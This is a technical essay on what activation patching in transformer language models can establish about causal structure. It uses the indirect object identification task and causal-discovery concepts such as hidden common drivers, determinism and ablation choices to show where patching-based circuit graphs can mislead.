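# What activation patching over sequence positions can and cannot establish about causal structure

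## Activation patching and causal graphs over time

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores its activations, the intermediate numbers computed on the way to an output. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and, during that run, overwrites one activation with its stored value. The size of the change in the output measures how much that activation matters to the difference between the two inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If the model no longer answers "Paris" when the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower in the prompt, but does so again when one activation is copied from the Eiffel Tower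 run, the component that produced that activation is probably important for the answer. The technique and its close variants are also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers often patch one position in that sequence at a time and plot the results as a heat map, with the model's layers on one axis and the positions on the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how language models recover from corrupted input, builds such a map for each example and finds that a few positions account for most of the effect. Researchers use maps like this, along with finer experiments, to draw graphs in which arrows run from earlier words to later ones.

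Climate scientists and neuroscientists were drawing similar graphs before activation patching existed. They measure many quantities over time and try to work out which one drives which, and after what delay. They can seldom experiment on the whole system, so they infer the graph from statistics, and they have described in some detail the errors this can produce. Patching is an experiment, so it avoids some of these errors, but not all of them.

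The words "faithfulness" and "causal" cause confusion because they have different meanings in causal discovery and in work on neural networks. In causal discovery, the inference of causal graphs from data, faithfulness is the assumption that effects do not cancel each other out, so every real causal link shows up as a statistical dependence. In work on neural networks, it is a score for how well a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly carries out a task, reproduces the whole network's behaviour when the researcher disables everything else. These meanings are unrelated, and calling the first the "no-cancellation assumption" and the second "circuit faithfulness" distinguishes them. In a language model's "causal attention mask", "causal" refers only to order. The mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones but does not determine which earlier tokens affect which later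 ones.

### Layers and positions

The models in question are decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT series and most language models since. One can picture a run of such a model as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, the tutorial of a software library for this kind of work, uses prompts of 15 tokens in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers, so its grid has 180 cells. Each cell holds a vector, in this model a list of 768 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector in a column the residual stream. At the bottom of the column the stream encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Every layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

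x(l + 1, i) = x(l, i) + outputs of layer l's attention heads at i + output of layer l's MLP at i

Here x(l, i) is the stream at position i at the start of layer l. Layers only add to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite. This persistence of information at a single position is the counterpart of autocorrelation in statistics, the dependence of a series on its own past values.

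Attention heads are the only components that move information between columns. For each destination position i, a head computes a weight A(i, j) for every source position j, and its output at i is

W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x(l, j)

where W_V and W_O are matrices that training has fixed. The weights determine where the information comes from. The matrices determine which part of it the head copies and in what form it arrives. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 altogether. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right) works inside a single column, and so does layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Arora (2022), in *Some intuitions about transformers*, adds that an MLP can still use whatever attention has already brought to its position. The label on a column can mislead for the same reason: by the middle layers, the stream above a full stop may contain a summary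 of the whole sentence.

The mask sets A(i, j) to zero whenever j comes after i. An activation at layer l and position i can therefore affect one at a later layer m and position j only if j ≥ i. With 15 positions, there are 105 pairs of different positions, and any of the 144 heads could connect the earlier position in a pair to the later one, which makes 15,120 possible forward links. The mask excludes the same number of backward links, but it doesn't determine which forward links a given task uses.

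### The indirect object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). One can solve it by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names, and labelled positions by their role in the sentence. The roles in the example are as follows, with a start-of-text marker as position 0.

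| Role | Token | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, first mention of the subject | John | 2 | Heads at S2 attend to this position |
| S1+1, the token after it | and | 3 | Previous token heads copy information about S1 to here |
| IO, the indirect object | Mary | 4 | Name mover heads at END copy the name from here |
| S2, second mention of the subject | John | 10 | Duplicate token heads and induction heads register that the name has occurred before |
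| END, the last token | to | 14 | S-inhibition heads bring in the information from S2 and steer the name movers away from the repeated name |

Wang and colleagues traced this route backwards from the output with path patching, a finer technique that alters only what one component passes to a chosen later one. Their full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table omits two of the classes, both active at END: negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer, and backup name movers, which take over when a researcher disables the ordinary ones. With everything outside the circuit disabled, the model kept 87 per cent of its performance, which is the circuit's faithfulness in the second sense above.

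GPT-2 small is good at the task, though how good depends on the measure. Over 100,000 examples, it ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model.

### One patch, step by step

The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt, here "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to", for which the right answer is "John". The prompts differ only at S2. In both runs the model has to recognise English, find the names and predict that a name comes next, so the comparison leaves out this shared work. A researcher tests a single cell, say S2 at layer 5, as follows.

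1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the residual stream in every cell.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, stop as layer 5 begins, and replace the vector at S2 with the stored clean one. Let the remaining layers compute from there as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the outputs of the two unpatched runs.

Repeating the third step for every cell takes 180 patched runs.

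The usual measure of the output is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is in this case the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises every name equally has no effect on it. Averaged over the eight prompts of the TransformerLens example, the clean runs have a logit difference of +3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The corrupted runs have −3.55. (The figures mirror each other because each prompt doubles as the corrupted version of its partner.) A recovery score places the patched run on a scale between the two:

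recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (patched + 3.55) / 7.10

A patch that leaves the logit difference at −3.55 scores 0. One that raises it to 2.13 scores 5.68 / 7.10, or 0.8, and one that fully restores the clean value of 3.55 scores 1. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. A patch that lowers the logit difference to −4.26 scores −0.1, and one that raises it past the clean value to 4.26 scores 1.1.

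The middle of the scale is harder to interpret than the ends. A patch can produce a logit difference of 0, which scores 0.5, either by carrying over half of the relevant information or by destroying the model's preference between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this false positive and advise checking each answer's logit separately. They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Components contribute additively to logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

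On the heat map, high scores sit at S2 in the early layers and move to END at layers 7 and 8. Other positions stay close to zero. Some of these scores were certain before anyone ran the model. The two prompts share positions 0 to 9, and the mask keeps the change at S2 from reaching them, so a patch in any of those 120 cells replaces a vector with an identical one and must score 0. In the bottom row, before any layer has acted, a patch at S2 turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one and must score 1, while patches at the four positions after it must score 0. Only the other 55 cells had to be measured. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda finds it interesting that the information does not pass through the words between S2 and END, and that the transition is fairly sharp.

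This example uses denoising, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, whereas noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. When either of two components is enough for the behaviour, each is sufficient but not necessary, and when the model needs both, each is necessary but not sufficient.

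Published scores also use different denominators. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures patches meant to flip the answer by the fractional decrease in logit difference, with 0 per cent for no change. Noising that lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 0 scores 100 per cent on that scale. The same patch scores only 50 per cent on a scale that runs from the clean to the corrupted value.

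Patching in either direction tests the effect of the differences between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of one prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and another about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that handle the difference between the two people. It misses any component that represents the fact that the answer should be a country, because that component is in the same state in both runs.

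### Observing a variable and setting it

Causal theory can describe a patch exactly, as an intervention in a structural causal model. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and, usually, a random term. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention sets a variable by replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving all the other equations unchanged. Runge (2018), in *Causal network reconstruction from time series*, writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y after such an intervention. The ordinary conditional distribution P(Y | X = x) describes Y in the cases where X happens to equal x. Under the definition Runge uses, X causes Y if and only if an intervention on X has an effect on Y.

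When a third variable drives both X and Z, observing X and setting X can lead to different predictions about Z. Suppose X = U + noise and Z = U + noise, where U and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who observes X = 2 should expect Z to be about 1, because a high X suggests a high U. Someone who sets X to 2 should expect Z to be 0, because the intervention cuts the connection from U to X, so X no longer carries information about U.

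A transformer is a structural causal model whose equations are already written out. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph, and its components as mediators, variables that stand between the input and the output. For an input x, a mediator z and an output measure m, they define the indirect effect as

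IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

where z1 is the value that z takes naturally on x, and z2 is some other value. When z2 comes from a run on a different prompt, the formula describes activation patching, in the noising direction if x is the clean prompt.

Patching a transformer differs from most causal discovery because the full causal graph is already known. That graph is very large, since a component can draw on nearly everything below it, so researchers look for the much smaller graph of connections that the model uses for one task. The equations also have no random term, so the prompt determines every activation and all variation in the data comes from the choice of prompts.

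### Time-series graphs and their assumptions

Researchers who cannot intervene have to rely on conditional distributions. In 1969 Clive Granger proposed, as a working rule, that X causes Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what all other past information provides. Later work generalised the rule into the time-series graph, which has a node for each variable at each time step and an arrow from X at time t − τ to Y at time t if the two remain dependent given the rest of the past. The delay τ is the lag. In a transformer, the lag corresponds to the distance between source and destination positions, so the step from S2 to END in the shops sentence has a lag of four tokens.

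Time order rules out effects of later events on earlier ones, as the causal mask does for positions in a transformer. If X and Y are independent given Z, the data fit a chain from X through Z to Y, the reverse chain, or a Z that causes both, and only the order of events can rule some of these out. A transformer's layers are also ordered, and a time series has no equivalent of this second order.

An arrow in a time-series graph stands for a cause only under certain assumptions. Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier compared several families of methods in *Survey and Evaluation of Causal Discovery Methods for Time Series* and concluded that none stands out in all situations, because each relies on assumptions that may not suit a given dataset. Runge sets out five assumptions that bear on patching.

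No unmeasured variable must cause two measured ones, an assumption called causal sufficiency. In Runge's example, an unmeasured U affects X and, one step later, Z. The estimated graph then has an arrow from X to Z, although manipulating X would not change Z. It also has a false arrow to Z from Y, a variable that only drives X, because conditioning on X makes Y and U dependent. Anyone can record every activation of an open model, so none has to stay hidden, but published graphs cover only part of the model. Wang and colleagues, for example, did not intervene on MLPs in their main experiments.

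The Markov condition assumes that once a variable's direct causes are known, the rest of the past doesn't help predict it. Runge violates this condition in a system with only two real links by adding slowly varying noise that depends on its own past, and the estimated graph fills with spurious links. In a transformer, the condition holds exactly for whole rows of the grid, because the streams at layer l, up to and including position i, determine the stream at layer l + 1 and position i. It need not hold for a few heads selected from those rows.

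The no-cancellation assumption is easiest to understand from a case where it fails. Runge gives this one:

X(t) = noise

Y(t) = 0.6 X(t − 1) + noise

Z(t) = 0.6 Y(t − 1) − 0.36 X(t − 2) + noise

X affects Z through Y with strength 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and directly with strength −0.36. These effects sum to zero, so X and Z are statistically independent even though two causal paths connect them. Setting X alone does not reveal the paths, because Z does not change; one would have to set X while holding Y fixed. Coefficients drawn at random would almost never cancel exactly, as Runge notes, but with limited data near-cancellation looks the same. Opposing effects do occur in transformers. For example, the negative name movers reduce the effect of the name movers, but do not eliminate it.

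Determinism also violates the assumption. If X is an exact function of Z, then fixing Z also fixes X, and a test will find no dependence of Y on X even if X appears in Y's equation. Every activation in a transformer is an exact function of the prompt. Observing activations without intervening therefore seems to me a poor basis for a causal graph, which is a strong reason to intervene.

Correlations between activations are a poor basis for a causal graph, which is a strong reason to intervene on the activations.

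The fourth assumption excludes instantaneous effects, in which one variable affects another within the same time step. These effects appear whenever the measurements are coarser than the process, as when climate researchers average daily data into months. They do not arise in the transformer grid while the layers stay separate, because each row depends only on the row below. But a graph that shows only positions merges all the layers at each position into one point, so everything that happens between those layers is treated as simultaneous.

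Stationarity, finally, means that a link present at one time is present at all times in the period under study, though its strength may vary. Time-series researchers need it because they usually have a single history and must pool its time steps. Runge mentions the alternative of using many independent realisations of the process, and a patching study does something similar when it averages over many prompts. It can then estimate the link from S2 to END without assuming that the same link recurs elsewhere in the sentence, but S2 and END must play the same roles in every prompt.

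A patching study has a large advantage over a climate study because researchers know the model's equations and can set any of its variables. Even so, the IOI heat map is consistent with more than one mechanism. As Nanda points out, the map shows where the identity of the second subject goes, but not what the model computes from it. GPT-2 small detects the repetition at S2 and passes the result to END. A model that instead copied the name itself to END, and compared it with the earlier names only there, could produce the same map. The map also doesn't show which components connect to which.

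## Hidden common drivers: what intervening removes and what it leaves

In Runge's example of a hidden common driver, an unmeasured U affects both X and Z, a measured Y affects only X, and the estimated graph has false arrows to Z from both X and Y. Runge gives no equations for this example, but simple ones show how large the errors can be. Leaving out the delays, suppose

X = Y + U + noise

Z = U + noise

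where Y, U and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction of Z from the other measured variables is then

predicted Z = 0.5 X − 0.5 Y

Neither X nor Y affects Z, though someone who read this as a causal model would conclude that X raises Z and Y lowers it. X helps predict Z because a high X suggests a high U. Y is independent of Z, but it helps because it shows how much of X comes from something other than U. Subtracting Y from X leaves U plus noise, and half of that is the best guess at U. Conditioning on X opens the path Y → X ← U → Z, so a researcher who controls for X as a precaution creates a second false arrow, from Y to Z.

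Y can also help solve this problem. Y and Z are independent unless we condition on X, and the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm uses such independences to delete arrows like the one from Y to Z. The arrow from X to Z also becomes doubtful, because if X affected Z, Y would affect Z through X, and the two would correlate unless something cancelled the effect. Y therefore works as a natural experiment on X. But many datasets contain no such variable, and FCI then leaves some links undetermined. The method is also statistically fragile. In simulations from Gerhardus and Runge (2020), *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, with 500 time steps and strong autocorrelation, an older variant of FCI usually missed the connection between two variables that shared a hidden driver. It also gave a real link elsewhere in the graph the wrong delay.

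### Forcing the value of one head

Patching replaces the natural experiment with a deliberate one. Imagine two attention heads, A and B, in the same layer of a transformer. Both copy a value U from the residual stream, and the later layers use only B to compute the output Y:

A = U, B = U, Y = B

Suppose that U is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Run | U | A | B | Y | Recovery |
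|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A from the clean run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with B from the clean run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across any mixture of such prompts, A and Y correlate perfectly, yet forcing A to its clean value leaves the output unchanged. The patch replaces the equation A = U with A = 1, while B still reads U from the stream. The stored 1 came from a run in which U was also 1, but the patch copies only A's value from that run. Since the network has no random term, the patched run can differ from the unpatched one only in A and in whatever A affects. One patched run is therefore enough to establish the effect for that pair of prompts, whereas climate researchers cannot rerun a year with one variable changed.

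The known computation graph determines which way causal arrows can point. Across positions, the causal mask lets earlier positions affect later ones but not the reverse, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models, points out. At a single position, earlier layers can affect only later ones. A and B belong to the same layer, so neither can affect the other, however strongly they correlate. Any arrow between one of them and a later component must point to the later component.

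Correlations like the one between A and B are common in real models. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports regressions that predict one head's key vectors, which help determine where the head attends, from the keys of other heads. On about 30,000 tokens of web text, the five best predictors together explained on average 76 per cent of the variance in a head's keys in Llama-3.1 8B. Before training, a single predictor explained less than 5 per cent on average. By the later training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, most heads had their best predictor in the same layer. The architecture allows no link between heads in the same layer, so an arrow between them in a circuit graph would be false. They correlate because they read the same stream, and because training makes their key matrices read overlapping parts of it. The correlation is still strong enough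 to be useful for saving memory. Storing some heads' keys and values and reconstructing the rest halves the memory these vectors take up, and lowers Falcon3-10B's scores on five benchmarks by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

### What natural runs leave open

Determinism creates a problem that more data cannot solve. Runge illustrates it with this model, in which c is greater than 0:

X = f(Z)

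Y = g(Z) + cX + noise

Because Z fixes X exactly, a conditional-independence test misses the link from X to Y. Runge notes that one could argue for leaving X out and writing Y as a function of Z alone. This makes sense when nobody can change X separately from Z. In a transformer, however, X might be a head's output and Z the stream the head reads, and a researcher can overwrite X without changing Z. Suppose f(Z) = Z, g(Z) = Z and c = 0.5. When Z is 2, Y is 3 on average, and setting X to 0 lowers that average to 2.

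The model with two heads shows how much remains open without such an intervention. Replace Y = B with

Y = B + k(A − B)

for any number k. A equals B on every prompt, so the added term is always zero, and all the recorded activations and outputs stay the same. Patching A, however, now gives a recovery of k. That is 0 in the original model, 1 if the output depends only on A, and 0.5 if it depends equally on both heads. With k = −1, the patch pushes the output in the wrong direction. No statistic computed from natural runs can distinguish these models, because their natural runs are identical.

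Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this result. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. Researchers often select features whose activity varies with some behaviour, then steer or disable them to change it. Guo and colleagues ask whether this observed covariation determines the effect of the intervention. In their proof, they add a term to the model's response that is zero on every natural activation but can have any slope in directions in which natural activations never vary. If an intervention moves the activations in such a direction on average, the observational data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless the added terms can be ruled out on other grounds. In their own evaluation, groups of comparable prompts had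 at most eleven members, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which those prompts varied.

Guo and colleagues also measured how much this matters in practice. They disabled single features in models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families and compared the effects with two kinds of prediction. Gradients, which measure a model's local response to a small change, predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases with a nonzero effect. Linear regressions on natural activations predicted it in only 17 to 35 per cent. These regressions use activations from only the final position, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt. In an example chosen after the fact, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Disabling the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed the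 probability of "Turkish", whereas disabling the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Graphs inferred from activations alone

Some researchers nevertheless infer graphs from recorded activations, because testing every possible link by intervention is expensive. One approach applies Granger's rule to them. Transfer entropy extends the rule to nonlinear dependence:

TE(X → Y) = I(past of X; present Y | past of Y)

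Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the past of X reduces uncertainty about the present Y when the past of Y is already known. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes transfer entropy as a measure of directed predictive dependence, and mentions its use to infer influence between units of recurrent neural networks. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) uses transfer entropy to track what it calls causal relations among the "quantum masks" of a classifier. But these components all change with each sweep of training, so the training itself is an obvious candidate for a common driver.

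Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, a guide to a set of circuit-analysis tools, adapts the measure to transformers by treating layer order as time. The tool estimates how much information a component X provides about a later component Y beyond what all the other components that could influence Y provide. It keeps the links that recur across many random subsamples of the data.

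The two-head model, with Y = B, shows why this is difficult. Let U be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Tested alone, A and B each provide one bit of information about Y, so both appear to drive it. When the test conditions on the other head, each provides zero bits, so neither appears to drive Y. Neither test recovers the correct graph, which has a link from B only. Conditioning on too little leaves false links created by common drivers, but in a deterministic network, conditioning on everything relevant also removes the real links. Subsampling does not help, because the same error recurs in every subsample.

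Yuan and Shou, in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, describe how Granger's test can find a false causal link or miss a real one. If X affects Y after one step and Z after two, and nobody records X, then the past of Y helps to predict Z, and Y appears to cause Z. The same can happen when layers are treated as time steps. If a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 6 read the same information from the stream, the earlier head will look like a cause of the later one. Yuan and Shou's example of a missed link has two variables that copy each other's previous value at every step. Each is perfectly predictable from its own past, so Granger's test finds no link in either direction, although each completely determines the other.

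Mechanistic Validity presents its links only as candidates, which activation patching must then confirm. Screening links statistically first can save a lot of computation, and patching will then remove the false links that common drivers create. However, patching cannot restore a real link that the statistical step has discarded. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly builds a network of features from different layers that tend to be active together, then disables whole clusters of connected features and observes how the model's behaviour changes. This tests whether the features in a cluster matter jointly, but does not test the individual links between them.

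Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, combine intervention and statistics more closely. They trained an autoencoder to recognise twelve features that correspond to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. A language model then answered the same 30 questions about itself in each of 50 rounds. For each answer, it saw only the other 29 questions and its previous-round answers to them, so answers could influence one another only from one round to the next. During the first 25 rounds, the researchers steered one feature by adding its vector to the activations while the model answered four of the questions. They ran ten trials for each of the twelve features.

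They drew the graph with J-PCMCI+, a time-series algorithm for several datasets recorded under different conditions, here the twelve kinds of steering. They applied it to the first 25 rounds, allowed only links between features with a delay of one round, and kept links that appeared in at least 70 per cent of 1,000 resampled datasets. The graph for Qwen3-32B has one dense cluster of depression features and another of mania features, with loops inside each cluster and far fewer links between the two clusters.

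Part of this evidence comes from interventions. Steering one feature raised others in later rounds, and many of them stayed high after the steering stopped, so the steered feature affects the others by some route. The individual arrows rest on statistics and on the assumption that no unmeasured feature drives two measured ones. Lee and colleagues call this assumption strong and often difficult to justify. One round affects the next only through the text of the answers, and twelve numbers are unlikely to capture all of that text. For example, a gloomy choice of words that none of the features captures could raise guilt in one round and negativity in the next.

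The researchers also assumed that steering directly affects only the feature it targets. If steering towards depressed mood also directly makes the same answers express guilt, the steering is a common driver of both features. The algorithm could not have found this, because the researchers had excluded such links in advance.

Lee and colleagues calculated the effect sizes on the arrows by fitting an equation for each feature, changing one of the equation's inputs slightly, and recording how the prediction changed. They did not run new interventions on the language model to get these values. A direct test would steer one feature for a single round, hold the others at their recorded values, and compare the changes in the next round with the fitted effects. The study does steer features in simulated conversations and games, but those experiments measure effects on the model's decisions, so they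 do not test the arrows between features.

### The graph of the data and the graph of the computation

Other work uses transformers to find causal graphs of the outside world. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, train transformers to forecast time series and then measure how sensitive each forecast is to each past value. Their theorem states that variable j affects variable i after a delay of τ if and only if

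E[(∂ log p(X_i at t | past) / ∂ X_j at t − τ)²] > 0

Under the theorem, a past value is a direct cause exactly when changing it would change the predicted distribution. The theorem assumes that hidden variables create no extra dependence between a variable and its non-causes, that no effects are instantaneous, that the model's input reaches far enough back, and that no effects cancel each other.

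The graph in the theorem describes the process that generated the series. It has no nodes for heads or layers, and the result holds for any model that predicts the series well enough. The experiments support this. On realistic benchmarks covering air quality, traffic and medicine, the transformer's graphs scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A two-layer network without attention scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87. Networks with very different internals can therefore recover similar graphs. The F1 scores in the study's simulations, which reward finding real links and penalise reporting false ones, also measure agreement with the graph that generated the data. The researchers intervene by shifting the model's inputs by one standard deviation, without changing its components.

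Hidden drivers can make the model's causal graph differ from the world's. A transformer trained to predict Z from X and Y in Runge's system would learn something close to 0.5 X − 0.5 Y. Changing X at the input would then change the prediction, because the model uses X. A link from X to Z would therefore describe the model correctly, even though no such link exists in the world. Wang, Wang and Huang report this kind of error in their simulations, where the transformer tended to learn spurious links and its graphs became less accurate as the number of hidden variables grew.

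Math (2026), in *SEQ2CAUSE*, uses pretrained sequence models for a similar purpose. One application is finding which events in a vehicle's diagnostic log cause later events and failures, where the logs contain 29,100 types of event. The method compares the model's probabilities for a later event with and without a given earlier one, and Math bounds the method's errors in terms of how well the model predicts. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common drivers. A more accurate model gives a better graph of the vehicle but no more information about the model's own components. A patching study instead finds the links that a model uses, whether or not they correspond to anything in the world.

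### Common drivers in patching studies

A patch shows whether a component affects the output, and no common driver can distort that answer. The problem returns when a researcher draws an arrow between two components because patching each of them works. Suppose that A sits in an early layer and B in a later one. A might pass U on to B, or both might read U from the stream separately:

chain: A = U, B = A, Y = B

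parallel: A = U, B = U, Y = max(A, B)

With U at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, denoising either A or B scores 1 in both models. Only the chain has a link from A to B. Patching A and recording B can reveal this link, because B changes in the chain but not in the parallel model. Another test is to patch A while holding B at its corrupted value, which blocks the whole effect in the chain and none of it in the parallel model. Noising A would also separate the two, since B still maintains the output in the parallel model, but partial scores from a large model rarely give such a clear contrast.

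*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) studies models that fill in a masked word and can attend in both directions, so the order of positions does not constrain the direction of arrows in a causal graph. Intervening on a head's output at a comma interfered with the model's answer around layer 8, and intervening at the masked word did so a few layers later. The study combines these separate results with interventions on the heads' queries, keys and values to build what it calls a preliminary computational graph of how contextual cues reach the masked word. The query and key interventions help to show which positions a head connects, but they do not by themselves show that a later head uses what an earlier one wrote. A head at the masked word could read the cue directly rather than through the comma.

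Common drivers can also arise this way in the IOI task. Since the two prompts differ only at S2, the token there is a common driver of everything that responds to the difference. A duplicate token head at S2 and a head at END may both score highly even if the head at END does not use the duplicate token head's output. If the prompts differ in two places, there is a second driver.

Reading an attention weight as the strength of a causal link is a similar mistake, because the weight does not show whether later components use the information the head moves. Head A in the two-head model could attend strongly to the source of U and still have no effect on the output.

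The attention weight also doesn't show what caused the head to attend there. The name movers in GPT-2 small attend from END to the indirect object (IO) partly because of information that the S-inhibition heads bring from S2. Their attention pattern suggests an arrow from IO to END because it shows where the name comes from. The heat map, on which S2 scores highly and IO scores zero, shows where the difference between the prompts enters.

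In deep models, the position a head attends to may not be where the information originated. Wang, Wang and Huang found that attention weights were a much better guide to the graph of their data in one-layer transformers than in deep ones, where the weights revealed little. For example, a late-layer head that attends to "Mary" may collect information that earlier heads moved there from another position.

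## Choosing the replacement activation

A patch measures the effect of the difference between two activations, so the result depends on both the original activation and its replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language of the prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components handle the landmark. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country shows which components determine the kind of fact the model retrieves. The same cell of the grid can correctly score 0 in one of these experiments and 1 in another.

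### Deleting information and adding false information

Some replacements do not come from a chosen second prompt. The common options hold different things fixed and answer different questions.

| Method | What the researcher does | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token swap | Patches between two prompts that differ in a few words | Everything the prompts share | Does the activation carry the difference between them? |
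| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise to some input tokens, then restores one clean activation | The other tokens | Does the activation repair the damage? |
| Zero ablation | Sets the activation to zero | Nothing in the activation | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Inserts the average over a dataset | What the average preserves | Does variation around the average matter? |
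| Resampling | Inserts the activation from a random prompt | The component's usual range of values | Does the activation have to match this prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | Inserts the constant that does the least damage | Whatever a constant can supply | How well can the model do if the component carries nothing about this prompt? |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need. Spoofing adds false information, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with the information other components carry. The last four methods in the table use replacements that do not depend on the prompt, so they all delete everything the activation carried about it, but they differ in how much they spoof.

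Optimal ablation inserts the constant a* with the lowest expected loss:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the activation set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Therefore, no replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than a*, and Li and Janson attribute any further damage to spoofing. For the median component on IOI prompts, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that from resampling and 33 per cent of that from mean ablation. Most of the importance these methods assign to a typical component thus comes from false information.

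Optimal ablation is suited to testing whether the model needs a component at all. It can't show which property of the prompt the component carries, and its definition doesn't require a* to be close to the component's natural values. A token swap can isolate a property, but some tasks have no suitable partner prompt.

### Token swaps, noise and metrics

Gaussian noise was an early way to corrupt a prompt. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in 2023 with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. Corrupting the prompts with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping tokens produced hardly any peak. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.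 But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token swaps gave the more concentrated result.

In the IOI task, noise disrupted the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the subject (S2) in 500 prompts and recorded where the name mover heads attended. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. A token swap preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise split their attention between the indirect object (0.26) and the first mention of the subject (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then gave a recovery of 1.04 after a token swap and 0.49 after noise. A researcher who used only noise might conclude that the S-inhibition heads account for half of the effect.

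The metric can change which position looks important. In the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effect at the last subject token by the summed effect at the middle subject tokens. With token swaps, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect on probability, but the middle tokens had the larger effect on logit difference.

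Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After the swap at S2, the original answer has an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03 on average. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. Logit difference and KL divergence each detected both heads, but KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run, so it also registers changes unrelated to the two names.

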